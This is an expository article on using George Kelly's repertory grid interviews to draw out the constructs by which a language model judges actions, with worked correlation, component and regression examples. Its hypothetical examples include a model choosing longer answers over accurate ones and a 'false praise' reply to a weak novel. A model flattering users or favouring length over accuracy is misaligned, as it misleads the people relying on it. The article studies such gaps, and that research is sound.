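# Repertory grids for finding the constructs by which AI models judge actions

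## What is a repertory grid?

A repertory grid is a structured interview that draws out the dimensions a person uses to compare things, then has the person rate each thing on each dimension. The American psychologist George Kelly introduced it in 1955 in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs*, along with the theory of personality behind it. Kelly was a clinician, and his clients mostly compared people, such as a mother, a friend, a disliked acquaintance and themselves. Later users have applied the grid to incidents, jobs and consumer products. The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* counts some 3,000 studies that have used the technique.

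A respondent to a repertory grid must be able to compare things and put the comparison into words. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both. A researcher could therefore give a model a set of actions and ask it Kelly's questions, to try to learn which dimensions it uses to judge some actions better than others. No published study appears to have done this from beginning to end. The evidence on whether it would work comes mostly from studies of single steps and from long experience with human respondents.

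### Kelly's theory

In Kelly's account, people behave rather like scientists. They form expectations, act on them, and either revise them or avoid the evidence when events turn out otherwise. These expectations rest on two-ended distinctions, such as exciting–dull, which Kelly called constructs (Winter, 2026, *Personal Construct Psychology*, a review of the field). Someone who sees a new colleague as suspicious rather than trusting, for example, already expects certain things of him. Each person's constructs form a system in which some rank above others. No two systems are quite the same, though those of people from a similar culture have much in common.

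Fransella, Bell and Bannister (2004), in *A Manual for Repertory Grid Technique*, explain what a grid measures using the example of Fred, an invented man who believes that people with cold eyes are mean with money. Fred judges 100 people on both points. He finds 28 cold-eyed and mean, 51 warm-eyed and generous, 19 warm-eyed and mean, and 2 cold-eyed and generous, which gives a correlation of 0.61. Grid users take this as a result about Fred, for whom the two constructs share about 37 per cent of their meaning (the square of the correlation). They are not using it to learn how eyes relate to money, so it doesn't matter whether Fred is right.

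Kelly wanted the respondent's own dimensions because he wanted to see the world as the respondent saw it, and a psychologist's dimensions may divide it differently. Even when people use the same words, they may mean different things by them. Fransella and Bannister found in 1967 that supporters of both the Labour and Conservative parties in Britain linked being proud of being British with being likely to vote Conservative. But Labour supporters also linked that pride with being prejudiced, while Conservative supporters linked it with being free of prejudice. For the same reason, Fransella and colleagues insist that a construct is "a discrimination, not a verbal label". Kelly thought people have many constructs they have no words for.

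### Elements, triads and poles

The elements of a grid are the things a respondent compares. The interviewer shows three of them, a triad, and asks how two are alike and differ from the third. In *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, participants first practised by comparing animals. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, a participant might answer that the cat and the dog are suitable as pets and the elephant is not. The likeness (suitable as a pet) is the emergent pole of the construct, and the contrast is the implicit pole, which people often leave unsaid until asked.

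Much of a construct's meaning comes from that second pole. In an example from the *Manual*, calling Mary honest denies that she is a crook, or perhaps that she is evasive, but not that she is a battleship. For *An exploration of the professional identity of clinical academics*, Burke, Misstear and Hennessy (2022) interviewed ten doctors who divide their time between patients and research. They point out that the opposite of "good mentor" may be "unsupportive mentor" or merely "not interested in mentoring". The two poles also make the arithmetic possible because they form a scale, whereas a one-ended concept only lets a respondent put things in or leave them out.

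The interviewer keeps presenting triads until the respondent has no new constructs to offer or reaches an agreed number. Lin (2026), in *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan's social transition*, stopped at ten constructs for each of 63 mothers. The respondent then rates every element on every construct, usually from 1 at one pole to 5 or 7 at the other. The resulting table is the grid, with the elements along the top and the constructs down the side. A grid with fifteen constructs and ten elements contains 150 ratings. According to the George Kelly Society, most research suggests that the yield of new information begins to peak at about 15 to 20 constructs and a similar number of elements.

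Every construct has a range of convenience, the set of things to which it applies, and the elements in a grid should fall within the range of all its constructs. Prime–not prime, for example, applies to numbers but not to furniture. People can still sort or rate elements outside a construct's range, but the results can be misleading. Fransella and colleagues imagine a man who uses attractive–unattractive only of women. If he is told to sort everyone he knows, he puts some of the women and all of the men under "unattractive", which distorts the construct's links with all his others. The same can happen with actions, since a respondent told to rate them all on honest–dishonest will give a rating not only to answering a customer's question but also to putting a list in alphabetical order, which the construct hardly fits.

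### A clinical grid and an organisational one

Wozniak, Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Change in self-construal*, worked with 12 women in two English mother and baby units, psychiatric wards that admit mothers together with their infants. The ten elements included the woman's actual self, her ideal self, her self before motherhood, another mother on the ward and a friend with children. The women produced 129 constructs from triads, a little under 11 each, said which pole of each they preferred, and rated the elements on a ten-point scale. Several used the word "relaxed", which some opposed to "anxious" and one to "threatened", making her construct about other people rather than mood. Around discharge, eight women repeated the exercise with their original constructs, and seven rated their actual self closer to their ideal self than before. The study shows change on scales the women made themselves,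 but with eight women and no comparison group, it cannot show that the ward caused the change.

The elements in Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, come closer to actions. The researchers asked 103 middle managers in a large European defence organisation to recall six incidents each, three near misses and three accidents, and to compare how they had anticipated and responded to them. The managers gave 659 constructs, about 6.4 apiece, and rated the incidents from 1 to 5. The researchers added one construct of their own, late–early activation of the response. Part of one manager's grid looked like this, with the incidents lettered a to f:

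| Pole rated 1 | a | b | c | d | e | f | Pole rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process not followed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Process followed |
| Hard skills | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Soft skills |
| Weak leadership | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Strong leadership |
| Late response | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Early response |

The second and third rows are identical, so this manager saw the responses that relied on soft skills as the strongly led ones. The bottom row is nearly the reverse, and the two incidents with the strongest leadership (e and f) had the latest responses. As with Fred's table, the pattern reflects how the person who filled it in sees things, and six incidents from one person can't establish anything about leadership in general.

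### How a grid differs from a questionnaire

In a questionnaire with fixed items, the author chooses the dimensions in advance. In *How Do Allied Health Professionals Construe the Role of the Remote Workforce?*, Campbell, Eley and McAllister (2016) gave a questionnaire of this kind to 562 Australian health workers, including dietitians and social workers. It was a personality inventory that scored seven traits from 140 statements, which respondents marked from "absolutely false" to "absolutely true". The researchers then interviewed 34 of these workers using repertory grids whose elements were work roles: the current job, the ideal job, and a successful professional in a remote area.

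One young worker, given the pseudonym Teagan, scored very high on harm avoidance, a trait that covers worry and fear of uncertainty. Everyone answers the same items, so her score can be compared with those of the general population. In her grid, the successful remote worker was 0.65 away from her ideal job, on a scale where 0 means identical, while for a colleague, Ben, the distance was 0.14. Teagan and Ben each supplied the constructs used to calculate these distances, so their grids also show what each thought remote work demanded.

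The George Kelly Society describes the respondent as in effect constructing a personal questionnaire. Two people's constructs may not match, which makes their grids harder to compare. Researchers often partly address this by giving everyone the same elements or by adding the same supplied construct to every grid, as Kutsch and colleagues did. The case for elicited constructs is, if anything, stronger with a language model, because the dimensions of a human inventory were chosen because people differ on them, and a model may sort actions along other lines.

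### The method's standing

Few people now pursue Kelly's psychology. Winter reports that it has declined in the United States, which has not hosted the field's international congress since 2011, and that most undergraduate psychology courses probably mention it little or not at all. It has grown in Serbia and the Czech Republic. The grid is more widely used than the theory, and many people use it with no interest in Kelly. Clinicians also still use it. *Construal of self as a mental health inpatient* (Wozniak, Hare and colleagues, 2025) found 21 grid studies of psychiatric inpatients that met its criteria.

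Kelly's followers have argued for decades about whether they rely too much on the grid. A survey of the literature in 1985 found grids in 96 per cent of the field's published empirical studies and called the reliance a crisis; by 1990 the figure had dropped only to 92 per cent. Some have since rejected quantitative grids altogether. Cummins held that they "have given Kelly a very bad name" and that only qualitative work suits the study of how people make meaning. Winter thinks that limiting research to qualitative work is as unfortunate as relying too much on grids, because a grid contains both the respondent's words and the ratings. His recent work includes a pilot grid whose elements were situations that one might regard as genocide. Some participants viewed some of these very positively, especially where their own group could count as the perpetrator, a view few people would volunteer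 if asked directly.

Winter has the stronger argument, but Cummins's complaint deserves attention when the respondent is an AI model. A model can fill in a thousand grids in an afternoon, so researchers will be strongly tempted to analyse the numbers without asking what the words meant.

### A language model as the respondent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. It writes by adding one piece after another. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, after which it can continue a sermon or a scam letter equally well. In post-training, they then give it sample answers to imitate and reward answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. The usual result is a persona, a character that the model plays. By default this is a helpful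 assistant, though a user's instructions can often make the model play a different one. While processing text, the network also computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. Researchers with access to the network can record and alter these, but have nothing comparable when a person completes a grid.

Post-training shapes both how a model describes good and bad answers and which answers it gives, and the two may not agree. Suppose a model compares pairs of answers to factual questions and, when asked what matters, says it prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones. Accurate–inaccurate is then a stated construct, one that the model names when asked. Suppose also that on new pairs the model usually picks the longer answer, regardless of which is more accurate. Long–short is then a predictive construct, one on which ratings predict the model's judgements of new cases.

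Even if length predicts which answer a model prefers, the model may be responding to something else, such as the extra examples that long answers often contain. An experimenter could test this by padding an answer with empty sentences, leaving its content alone, and checking whether the model's preference changes. If it does, long–short is a used construct, meaning that changing an action's position on it, with everything else held fixed, changes the judgement. If padding has no effect, length was predictive but not used. A construct can be stated by the model, predictive and used all at once. In an easy case, a model would pick the accurate answer, give accuracy as its reason, and change its choice when someone inserted an error. Kelly's own notion is closest to the used construct, since he allowed for constructs that can be seen only in the processes they govern.

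A construct may also play no part in judging better and worse. Fransella and colleagues distinguish evaluative constructs, such as intelligent–stupid, from merely descriptive ones, such as giants–pygmies. A construct's label is a poor guide to which kind it is. Long–short sounds as neutral as giants–pygmies, but it is evaluative for the model in the example because an answer's length affects whether the model judges it better or worse. Burke and colleagues had a practical way to tell the difference. Their ten doctors each rated six to eight colleagues and an imaginary ideal one on five-point scales, then gave each an overall rating for effectiveness. Ratings for honesty and integrity were closely related to the overall rating. Ratings for research experience were much less closely related to it, although "experienced" sounds like praise.

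## How would one interview a model with a grid?

A researcher could adapt the interviews psychologists use with people into a six-step protocol for a model. The researcher would choose a set of actions, group them into triads, ask the model for a likeness and a contrast in each triad, merge duplicate constructs, have the model rate every action on every construct, and collect the overall rating separately. Almost every question would go to the model in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains none of its earlier answers. This prevents the model from adjusting its answers to match earlier ones, as a person being interviewed might.

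Computers have run grid interviews since at least the 1970s. Shaw's *On Becoming a Personal Scientist* (1978) prints a full session with PEGASUS, an interviewing program that she and Laurie Thomas wrote and that grew out of a program from 1968. In the session, a user named Arthur compared ways of learning, such as lectures, seminars and films. Gaines and Shaw's *Computer Aided Constructivism* likens the program's technique to that of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by reusing the user's own phrases in its replies. PEGASUS could not process the meaning of Arthur's words, but it could compare his ratings and ask him about them, and several of its questions would suit a model.

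### Choosing the actions

Suppose a user sends a model a weak novel and asks for its opinion. The model could do any of six things:

| | Action | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | False praise | The novel is superb and ready for publishers |
| B | Blunt criticism | The plot is predictable and the characters are flat |
| C | Gentle criticism | The same two faults, with a real strength and a suggestion |
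| D | Refusal to comment | No opinion on creative work |
| E | Warm but vague reply | Congratulations on finishing, and no verdict |
| F | Asking first | A question about what feedback the writer wants, then candid feedback of that kind |

The model should see the replies written out in full and marked only with letters. The label "false praise" already contains a judgement, and a model that reads it can answer "honest–false" without judging anything. Short labels are also easy to misunderstand. In *The Repertory Grid*, a critical study of the method, Yorke (1983) describes giving science teachers the element "assessment", meaning day-to-day checks on pupils' progress. He had added a sentence explaining this and was glad he had, because some of the teachers were inclined to think of examinations.

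Specific elements may also give more stable ratings. Yorke had 17 teachers fill in grids and repeat the ratings a week later. Their ratings of individual pupils were more stable than their ratings of teaching situations. But he detected no difference in stability between specific situations from a teacher's own experience and general descriptions of teaching, though he had fewer of those grids to compare. The better reason to write the replies out is that the researcher then knows what the model is judging.

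The set needs bad actions as well as good ones. Shaw had one manager include the best and the worst project manager he had known, along with a cross-section of others. If all six replies to the novelist were honest, the construct honest–flattering could never come up, even if it mattered to the model. Letting the model supply all the actions would also be risky, because it might list only respectable ones. Yorke notes that people who supply their own elements can forget some or fix on one part of the subject. He thinks it may be an acceptable compromise for the researcher to supply a core set and the respondent to add to it.

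Choosing good elements takes some work. In *Does religious faith contribute to the preservation of personal value system*, Dvoinin, Kopeyko and colleagues (2025) compared the values of 65 people in Russia, some with schizophrenia and some without. Their elements were statements of value, such as "be healthy" and "seek to be with God". They began with 151 statements, cut them to 32, and then to 16 after trying them out on 40 people.

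Six actions are enough to show the method but too few for a study. ACAT's *The Use of the Dyad Grid in CAT*, a guide to grids in cognitive analytic therapy, says therapists can manage with 8 to 10 elements. A study of a model would need at least that many, from several situations. Kelly's student Dennis Hinkle pointed out in 1965 that a construct's meaning often depends on where one uses it, according to *Hinkle's theory of construct implications* in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology. "Honest" probably means something different among criminals than among friends. It may also mean something different in a book review than in a medical diagnosis, which a grid about one novel couldn't show.

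### Asking for the likeness and the contrast

Kelly's triad question needs little change for a model. Given replies A, B and C, a model might answer that B and C are honest and A is flattering. That yields the construct honest–flattering, with "honest" as the emergent pole. The model might instead pair A with C because both spare the writer's feelings, which would yield the construct gentle–harsh. Both answers are valid, so the researcher should show each triad more than once, changing the order of the replies each time.

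Wozniak and colleagues had each mother they interviewed describe the behaviour she meant by each pole. Such descriptions matter more with a model, because it will later rate the actions in contexts where it has no record of having coined the words. The model might explain that an honest reply mentions the predictable plot and a flattering one hides it. The interviewer can then include those examples wherever the construct appears.

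The interviewer asks only how the replies differ, because a model asked what makes one reply better may list the qualities that its post-training rewarded. The model may answer with a construct as mundane as long–short, and the overall ratings will help show whether that construct is evaluative.

Interviewers get the implicit pole in one of two ways. In the difference method, they ask how the third element differs from the pair. In the opposite method, which ACAT describes, they ask for the opposite of what the pair have in common. With A, B and C, the difference method gives "flattering", because A is flattering. The opposite method would probably give "dishonest", even if none of the three replies is dishonest.

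Psychologists have tested these methods on human respondents. In two experiments, the opposite method led people to give more positive emergent poles and more socially undesirable implicit ones, so their constructs came closer to a plain contrast between good and bad. The difference method produced more differentiated grids, in which the constructs sort the elements in more varied ways. In a larger experiment, 289 people each completed one of 16 versions of the grid, covering the combinations of four procedural choices. The difference method was again associated with higher differentiation, particularly when the elements were all positive.

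These results favour the difference method for models. Post-training teaches a model which answers people approve of, so a question that invites it to contrast good with bad could fill a grid with a dozen constructs that all mean approval. But more differentiation isn't always better. Dvoinin and colleagues found fewer and weaker links between values among their non-religious patients than in any other group, and took this as a sign that the patients' values had fragmented. A model that rated actions at random would also appear highly differentiated.

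With the difference method, the likeness and the contrast may not belong to one dimension. For example, a model could answer that B and C are honest while A is kind. But C is also kind, so honest–kind won't work as a scale. The researcher can catch this by asking whether any reply could fit both poles. If one could, the model should give a separate contrast for each word, which might produce honest–flattering and kind–harsh.

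### Which actions to show together

When 70 people compared styles of nutrition and two groups of 60 compared occupations, the combination of elements shown together had a pronounced effect on the content of their constructs in all three samples. The construct honest–flattering comes readily from A, B and C, but D, E and F contain no false praise and might instead lead a model to separate the replies that avoid giving a verdict from the one that gives it.

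An interviewer working with people has to pick a few triads, because 15 elements form 455 of them. Six actions form only 20, and a model can work through them all in minutes. If the researcher uses every triad, the choice of triads can't bias the result, although the choice of actions still can.

Pairs are simpler than triads, and six actions form 15 pairs. But when 24 people gave constructs by both methods for the same eight elements, triads produced a greater variety. The sample was small, but triads take so little work with a model that they make the better starting point. Pairs are still useful for actions that the triads fail to separate. When Arthur had rated tutorials and seminars much alike, PEGASUS prompted him for a construct that would distinguish them, and he gave small group–large group. If a model rated C and F alike on every construct, the same prompt might lead it to answer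 that only F involves finding out what the writer wants.

PEGASUS also told users to avoid constructs that put nearly all the elements at one end, because such constructs give little information about most of the set. A researcher should not copy this instruction. Among the six replies, only A contains an outright falsehood, and a construct that separated it from the other five might matter most to the model's judgement despite being lopsided.

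### Merging duplicates

Twenty triads, each shown several times, will produce many near-repeats, such as honest–flattering, truthful–sycophantic and candid–evasive. The interviewer need not discourage these. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid*, an online guide for clinicians, relays the advice that clients should say whatever comes to mind without worrying about repetition. Someone under pressure to say something new may invent a distinction they never use. That pressure doesn't arise when a model is shown each triad in a fresh context, because it has no earlier answers to avoid.

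The researcher should count the repeats while merging them. The same guide reports a 1975 study which concluded that the constructs people repeated most often were the most important to them. It is unknown whether this holds for a model, which may repeat a phrase simply because the phrase is common in text about feedback.

Similar wording and similar ratings are both poor evidence that two constructs are the same. Shaw lists several reasons why two constructs might match closely: they may be one idea under two labels, one may cover or imply the other, or they may happen to coincide on the elements in the grid. The PEGASUS program therefore asked for a counterexample. When a user named Arthur gave similar ratings on involvement–remoteness and flexible–rigid, it prompted him for something that was involving yet rigid, or flexible yet remote. He thought of a programmed text, a kind of self-teaching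 book, so the two constructs remained separate.

The same test works on the novel example. Honest–flattering and candid–evasive sound similar, but they differ on D, a refusal to comment, which is evasive but flatters no one. Honest–flattering and truthful–sycophantic can become one construct if neither the model nor the researcher can think of a reply that is truthful and flattering, or honest and sycophantic.

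Two constructs can differ even if the interviewee can't think of a counterexample. Arthur's most closely matched constructs were variable–specific content and like–dislike. He couldn't think of an exception but left both in the grid, which seems right. He may have liked only the activities whose content varied, but liking an activity is different from noticing that its content varies.

### Rating the actions

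The model then rates each action on each construct. With twelve constructs and six actions, that makes 72 ratings, each in a separate context that contains the user's request, one reply, and one construct with its two poles and their examples. Separate contexts keep the model from copying a rating from the previous row. They don't remove the halo effect, because the model still reads the whole reply each time, and a good general impression can influence every rating.

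When people do all the ratings in one sitting, the order can affect the results. In the experiment with 289 people, order mattered only in Kelly's original version, which combines triads with the difference method. In that version, people who rated one element on all the constructs before moving to the next had more differentiated grids than people who took one construct at a time. The same combination is proposed for the model, so a single long prompt that asked for the whole grid might introduce the same effect. Separate contexts avoid it, but they also prevent the model from comparing each rating with its other replies. The examples for each pole partly make up for that.

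The model also needs to rate the three actions that produced a construct. PEGASUS began by placing the matching pair at 1 and the odd one out at 5, then let the user revise these ratings. Arthur had paired tutorials with seminars for their involvement, but over two revisions he moved tutorials from 1 to 3, the middle of the scale. Similarly, a model that calls actions B and C honest may think one is more honest than the other.

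D contains no criticism, so it lies outside the range of convenience of gentle–harsh. Dvoinin and colleagues had people give such cases a 6, the middle of their 11-point scale. But people also give a 6 to a statement they think falls halfway between the poles, and the researcher can't tell the two apart. Gaines and Shaw provide a separate mark for "inapplicable", which lets an interviewer keep useful constructs that don't fit every case. In their example, whether a beach is sandy or stony may decide between two seaside resorts, even though the question makes no sense for a resort inland.

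The researcher should also swap the two poles in half the prompts, in case the model tends to choose whichever comes first. The researcher must record which prompts were swapped and reverse the ratings from those prompts before analysing them. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* warns that a careless arrangement of poles can distort most mathematical analyses of a grid.

For the overall rating, the model sees the request and one reply, and rates how good or bad the reply is, all things considered. The prompt should not mention any construct. If the model had just rated A as flattering, it might mark A down to be consistent, and the construct honest–flattering would then seem to predict a judgement it had helped to produce. Arthur's like–dislike ratings show the problem, since he gave them straight after rating the same activities on variable–specific content. A model can do the two tasks in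 separate contexts, whereas an interviewer can only put some time between them for a person.

An interview that shows each triad once takes 98 prompts: 20 triads, 72 ratings on constructs and 6 overall ratings. Repeat runs multiply that number, but the job is still small for a computer. Dvoinin and colleagues needed three and a half to four hours with each person, although their interview also included a long series of "why" questions.

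### Asking why a pole matters

Those questions belong to laddering, a technique that Hinkle devised in 1965 and others later named. The interviewer asks which pole of a construct a person prefers and why, then asks why each successive reason matters. *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD*, which describes software for running such interviews, gives an example about choosing jobs. Someone prefers a wide area of expertise to a narrow one because it makes a worker less expendable, which in turn brings financial stability. Dvoinin and colleagues stopped when a person had no more to say or repeated an earlier answer. They then asked for the opposite of the last answer, and the two together formed a construct for the grid.

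Laddering can uncover a contrast that is hard to guess from the first label. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* cites work from 1997 in which Serbs laddered the construct war–peace and reached, among others, the construct surviving–being slaughtered. Their preference for war makes more sense given that they saw slaughter as the alternative.

Some evidence supports Hinkle's view of where ladders lead. *Snakes versus ladders* (Neimeyer, 2001) reports laddering interviews with 103 university students. The students took longer to put the higher constructs into words and rated them as more important than the lower ones. The higher constructs also dealt more often with purpose and meaning, and less often with passing attitudes and interests. The timing result has no counterpart in a model, because the time a model takes to answer depends largely on how much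 text it produces.

If the researcher asks why honesty matters in the case of the novel, a model might reply that honest comments help the writer to improve the book, that a better book serves the writer's aims, and that people should be able to pursue their own aims. These answers may not reveal a value the model holds, because a model hardly ever runs out of reasons and can produce good ones for almost anything. The researcher should set a limit of perhaps five steps and also run a control, in which the model is told in a fresh context to suppose that it prefers the flattering reply and to ladder from there. If it moves just as easily from sparing the writer's feelings to keeping up the writer's confidence, and then to the writer's own aims, the original ladder mostly shows that the model is good at giving reasons.

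Two variants of laddering would be useful. The first, which some call pyramiding, moves downwards to more concrete constructs. If a researcher asks what an honest reply does, a model might answer that it names particular faults, which the researcher can then add or remove in an experiment. The second, Robert Neimeyer's dialectical laddering, is for people who can't say which pole of a construct they prefer, perhaps because both have drawbacks. A model might have this difficulty with blunt–tactful if it judges that bluntness hurts the writer and tact hides the faults.

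Hinkle's resistance-to-change method compares constructs two at a time. The interviewer asks the person to imagine having to change on one of them and to say on which he would rather stay the same. After going through every pair, the interviewer can see which constructs the person would give up last and check whether the answers are consistent. If the person chooses honesty over gentleness, and respecting the writer's wishes over honesty, then he should also choose respecting the writer's wishes over gentleness.

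Hinkle asked people how they would rather change themselves, but asking a model this invites a speech about its character. It seems better to ask about actions. The researcher could offer one reply that is honest but harsh and another that is gentle but flattering, and ask which is better. Ten constructs form 45 such pairs. If the model's answers often ranked construct A above B, B above C, and C above A, the most likely explanation would be that it has no fixed ranking of its constructs, or that their meaning shifts from one pair to the next.

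### Supplying constructs as well

The researcher can supply some of the constructs instead of eliciting them all from the model. According to *Design Phase*, a guide to planning grids, elicited constructs suit the study of one person, and supplied ones suit a search for patterns across a large group. For supplied constructs, the guide still recommends a pilot study in which people produce their own, so that the researcher can choose the most representative ones. Dvoinin and colleagues used both kinds, adding three constructs to those elicited from each person: meaningful–meaningless, possible harm to others–no harm to others, and matters to me–does not matter to me.

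A study of several models could do the same. Each model would produce its own constructs and then rate the actions on a short list common to all of them, perhaps including honest–dishonest and harmful–harmless. With people, the order matters, because someone who has just read "harmful" is more likely to use the word. Running each task in a fresh context avoids this problem with models. But the supplied words carry the researcher's assumptions, and two models may interpret "harmful" differently, so it would be unwise to treat the common list as a neutral measure.

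Supplied constructs can also cover what a model never mentions. If the model doesn't bring up length in any of the 20 triads, the researcher can still add long–short to the grid and see whether the overall ratings follow it. The researcher can measure length with a word count instead of asking the model to rate it.

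## How do ratings become dimensions of judgement?

After collecting the ratings, the researcher works out which constructs vary together and which vary with the overall rating, usually with correlation, principal component analysis and regression. The grid below is invented and small enough to check by hand. It covers the six replies to the novelist: false praise (A), blunt criticism (B), gentle criticism (C), a refusal to comment (D), a warm but vague reply (E) and asking first (F).

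| Pole rated 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | Pole rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Honest |
| Unkind | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Kind |
| Dismissive | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Respectful |
| Bad overall | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Good overall |

A real grid would have ten or more constructs, but three are enough to show how each calculation works and how easily a small grid can mislead.

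### Correlations between constructs

A correlation measures how closely two rows rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (exactly in step). To calculate it, the researcher first centres each row by subtracting the row's average, which here is 3.5 in all four cases. The honest row becomes −2.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5, 1.5, and the kind row becomes 0.5, −2.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 1.5. With x and y standing for the centred ratings, the formula is:

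r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Multiplying the two rows action by action and adding the products gives −0.5. The squares add up to 15.5 for honest and 13.5 for kind. The correlation is therefore −0.5 / √(15.5 × 13.5), or −0.03. The other pairs work the same way:

| | Kind | Respectful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Kind | | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Respectful | | | 0.79 |

Honesty and kindness are unrelated in this grid, while respect goes moderately with both. All three go with the overall rating, respect most closely.

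These figures depend heavily on the choice of actions. C and F are the two replies that are both honest and kind. Without them, the correlation between honest and kind drops from −0.03 to −0.94, and the respondent appears to see honesty and kindness as opposites. The effect is extreme because the grid is so small, but elements matter in larger grids too. *Which vary more in repertory grid data* (Bell, Vince and Costigan, 2002) found that in many data sets the elements contributed more to the variation in ratings than the constructs did.

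A correlation can also miss an important construct. Yorke describes the "hairpin construct", on which the best position is in the middle. Many people, for example, dislike both extremes of extrovert–introvert. Length may work like this for a model. If five replies had ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on short–long and overall ratings of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, the correlation would be exactly 0, even though length would predict the overall rating perfectly. Yorke suggests asking the respondent which point on each construct is best. With a model, it is also easy to plot the overall rating against each construct and look for a bend.

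Another difficulty is that a model that can answer "inapplicable" will leave some cells blank. Patrick Slater's INGRID, which became one of the standard programs for analysing grids, can't handle a row or column with a gap. Yorke calculated that blanks in just 7 per cent of the cells could eliminate an entire grid of 15 constructs and 15 elements if they fell in the wrong places. He preferred to compare each pair of elements on whichever constructs had ratings for both. The same approach works for correlations between constructs, although each correlation may then rest on a different set of actions.

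### From correlations to components

Twelve constructs have 66 correlations between them, too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis condenses them into a few new dimensions, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the constructs, after the researcher has divided each centred row by its standard deviation so that all the rows have the same spread:

component = w₁ × honest + w₂ × kind + w₃ × respectful

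The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Within that limit, the first component has the weights that spread the actions out as far as possible. The second spreads them as far as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Mathematically, the weights are the solutions of Rw = λw, where R is the table of correlations among the constructs, w is the list of weights and λ (an eigenvalue) is the component's variance. The variances add up to the number of constructs. Here they are 1.65, 1.03 and 0.32, and dividing each by 3 gives the component's share:

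| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.51 | −0.68 | 0.52 |
| Respectful | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Share of variance | 55% | 34% | 11% |

All three constructs have positive weights on the first component, so it looks like a measure of general approval, though a halo effect would produce the same pattern. F and C score highest on it and D lowest. The second component contrasts honesty with kindness, with blunt criticism at one end and false praise at the other.

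The calculation left out the overall rating, so the researcher can now check that rating against the components. It correlates 0.93 with the first and 0.00 with the second. A large component need not be evaluative. The second accounts for a third of the variation in the constructs but has no linear relation to the overall rating, because the respondent gives about equal credit for honesty and kindness, and a reply that gains one at the expense of the other ends up with much the same rating.

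Unmerged duplicates can distort the components. Suppose the grid also contained candid–evasive, with the same ratings as honest–flattering. The first component's share would rise only to 58 per cent, but the weight of kind on it would fall from 0.51 to 0.14, and the component would look like honesty even though the respondent's judgements hadn't changed. Yorke points out that a researcher who finds a dominant first component can't tell from the statistics whether the person sees things that way or the method produced the pattern.

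Software settings also affect the results. INGRID centres each construct on its own average, as in the example. *The joint representation of constructs and elements in repertory grid data* (Bell, 2004) shows that this removes a relationship between the constructs' averages and their weights on the first component. Centring also hides the fact that a model rated nearly every reply as honest, so a researcher should report the averages too. OpenRepGrid, a program for analysing grids, rotates the components by default, according to its guide *constructs pca*. Rotation redistributes the weights among the components and would change the table above.

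Someone has to name each component, and the name can mislead. Yorke invented a grid in which constructs to do with action correlated strongly with male–female, and INGRID's map then placed Margaret Thatcher near the male pole. Naming that dimension "masculinity" would have led to a silly conclusion about her. It is safer to describe a component by the actions at its two ends and to check the original ratings before interpreting it.

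### Weighing constructs against the overall rating

Regression finds the weighted sum of the constructs that comes closest to the overall rating, by making the squared errors as small as possible. For this grid the result is:

overall = −0.49 + 0.39 × honest + 0.45 × kind + 0.31 × respectful

The formula appears to fit very well. Its R², the usual measure of fit, is 0.90, meaning that it accounts for 90% of the variation in the overall rating. But respect has the smallest weight, even though it is the construct with the highest correlation with the overall rating.

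Psychologists who study professional judgement use both measures of a construct's importance. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of how nurses weigh a patient's signs, notes that relative weights can come from either regression or correlations. It uses correlations, dividing each one by the sum of them all. On the invented grid, this gives respect 38 per cent of the total weight, kindness 32 and honesty 30. Dividing the regression weights in the same way gives respect only 27 per cent, kindness 39 and honesty 34.

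The two measures disagree because respectful replies in this grid also tend to be honest and kind. When all the ratings are in standard deviations, the correlation of 0.79 between respect and the overall rating splits into 0.31 from respect itself, 0.23 from its link with honesty and 0.26 from its link with kindness (the sum is slightly higher because of rounding). The correlation is the right figure for guessing the overall rating from respect alone, while the regression weight is better suited to comparing two replies that are equally honest and kind but differ in respect. Neither measure establishes that respect is a used construct, which would take an experiment.

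The formula's errors can also be informative. It predicts 2.6 for false praise, which the respondent rated 2, and 3.3 for the warm but vague reply, which the respondent rated 4. No other error is nearly as large. The two replies differ by only one point each on honesty and respect, and not at all on kindness, so they may differ in a way the grid leaves out. A researcher could show the respondent both replies together and ask again how they differ. It might answer that the false praise could lead the writer to send a bad book to publishers.

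But with only six actions, an R² of 0.90 is weak evidence for the formula, which has four adjustable numbers (three weights and a constant) to match six overall ratings. Shuffling those ratings among the actions and refitting the formula would give an average R² of 0.60 across all possible shuffles. Replacing the ratings with random numbers would give an R² of 0.90 or more about one time in seven.

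The weights change a lot when a single action is left out. Without B, they become 0.44 for honesty, −0.23 for kindness and 0.80 for respect. Respect moves from last place to first, kindness now counts against a reply, and R² rises to 0.93. The formula then predicts an overall rating of 5.6 for B, on a scale that stops at 5, when the actual rating was 3. If the researcher leaves out each action in turn and predicts its rating from the other five, the typical error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.5 for guessing the average of the other five. Statisticians call this problem overfitting. *Cognitive success*, an article on how to justify rules of reasoning, describes it as fitting weights to accidental features of a sample that disappear in the long run.

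### Does the structure exceed chance?

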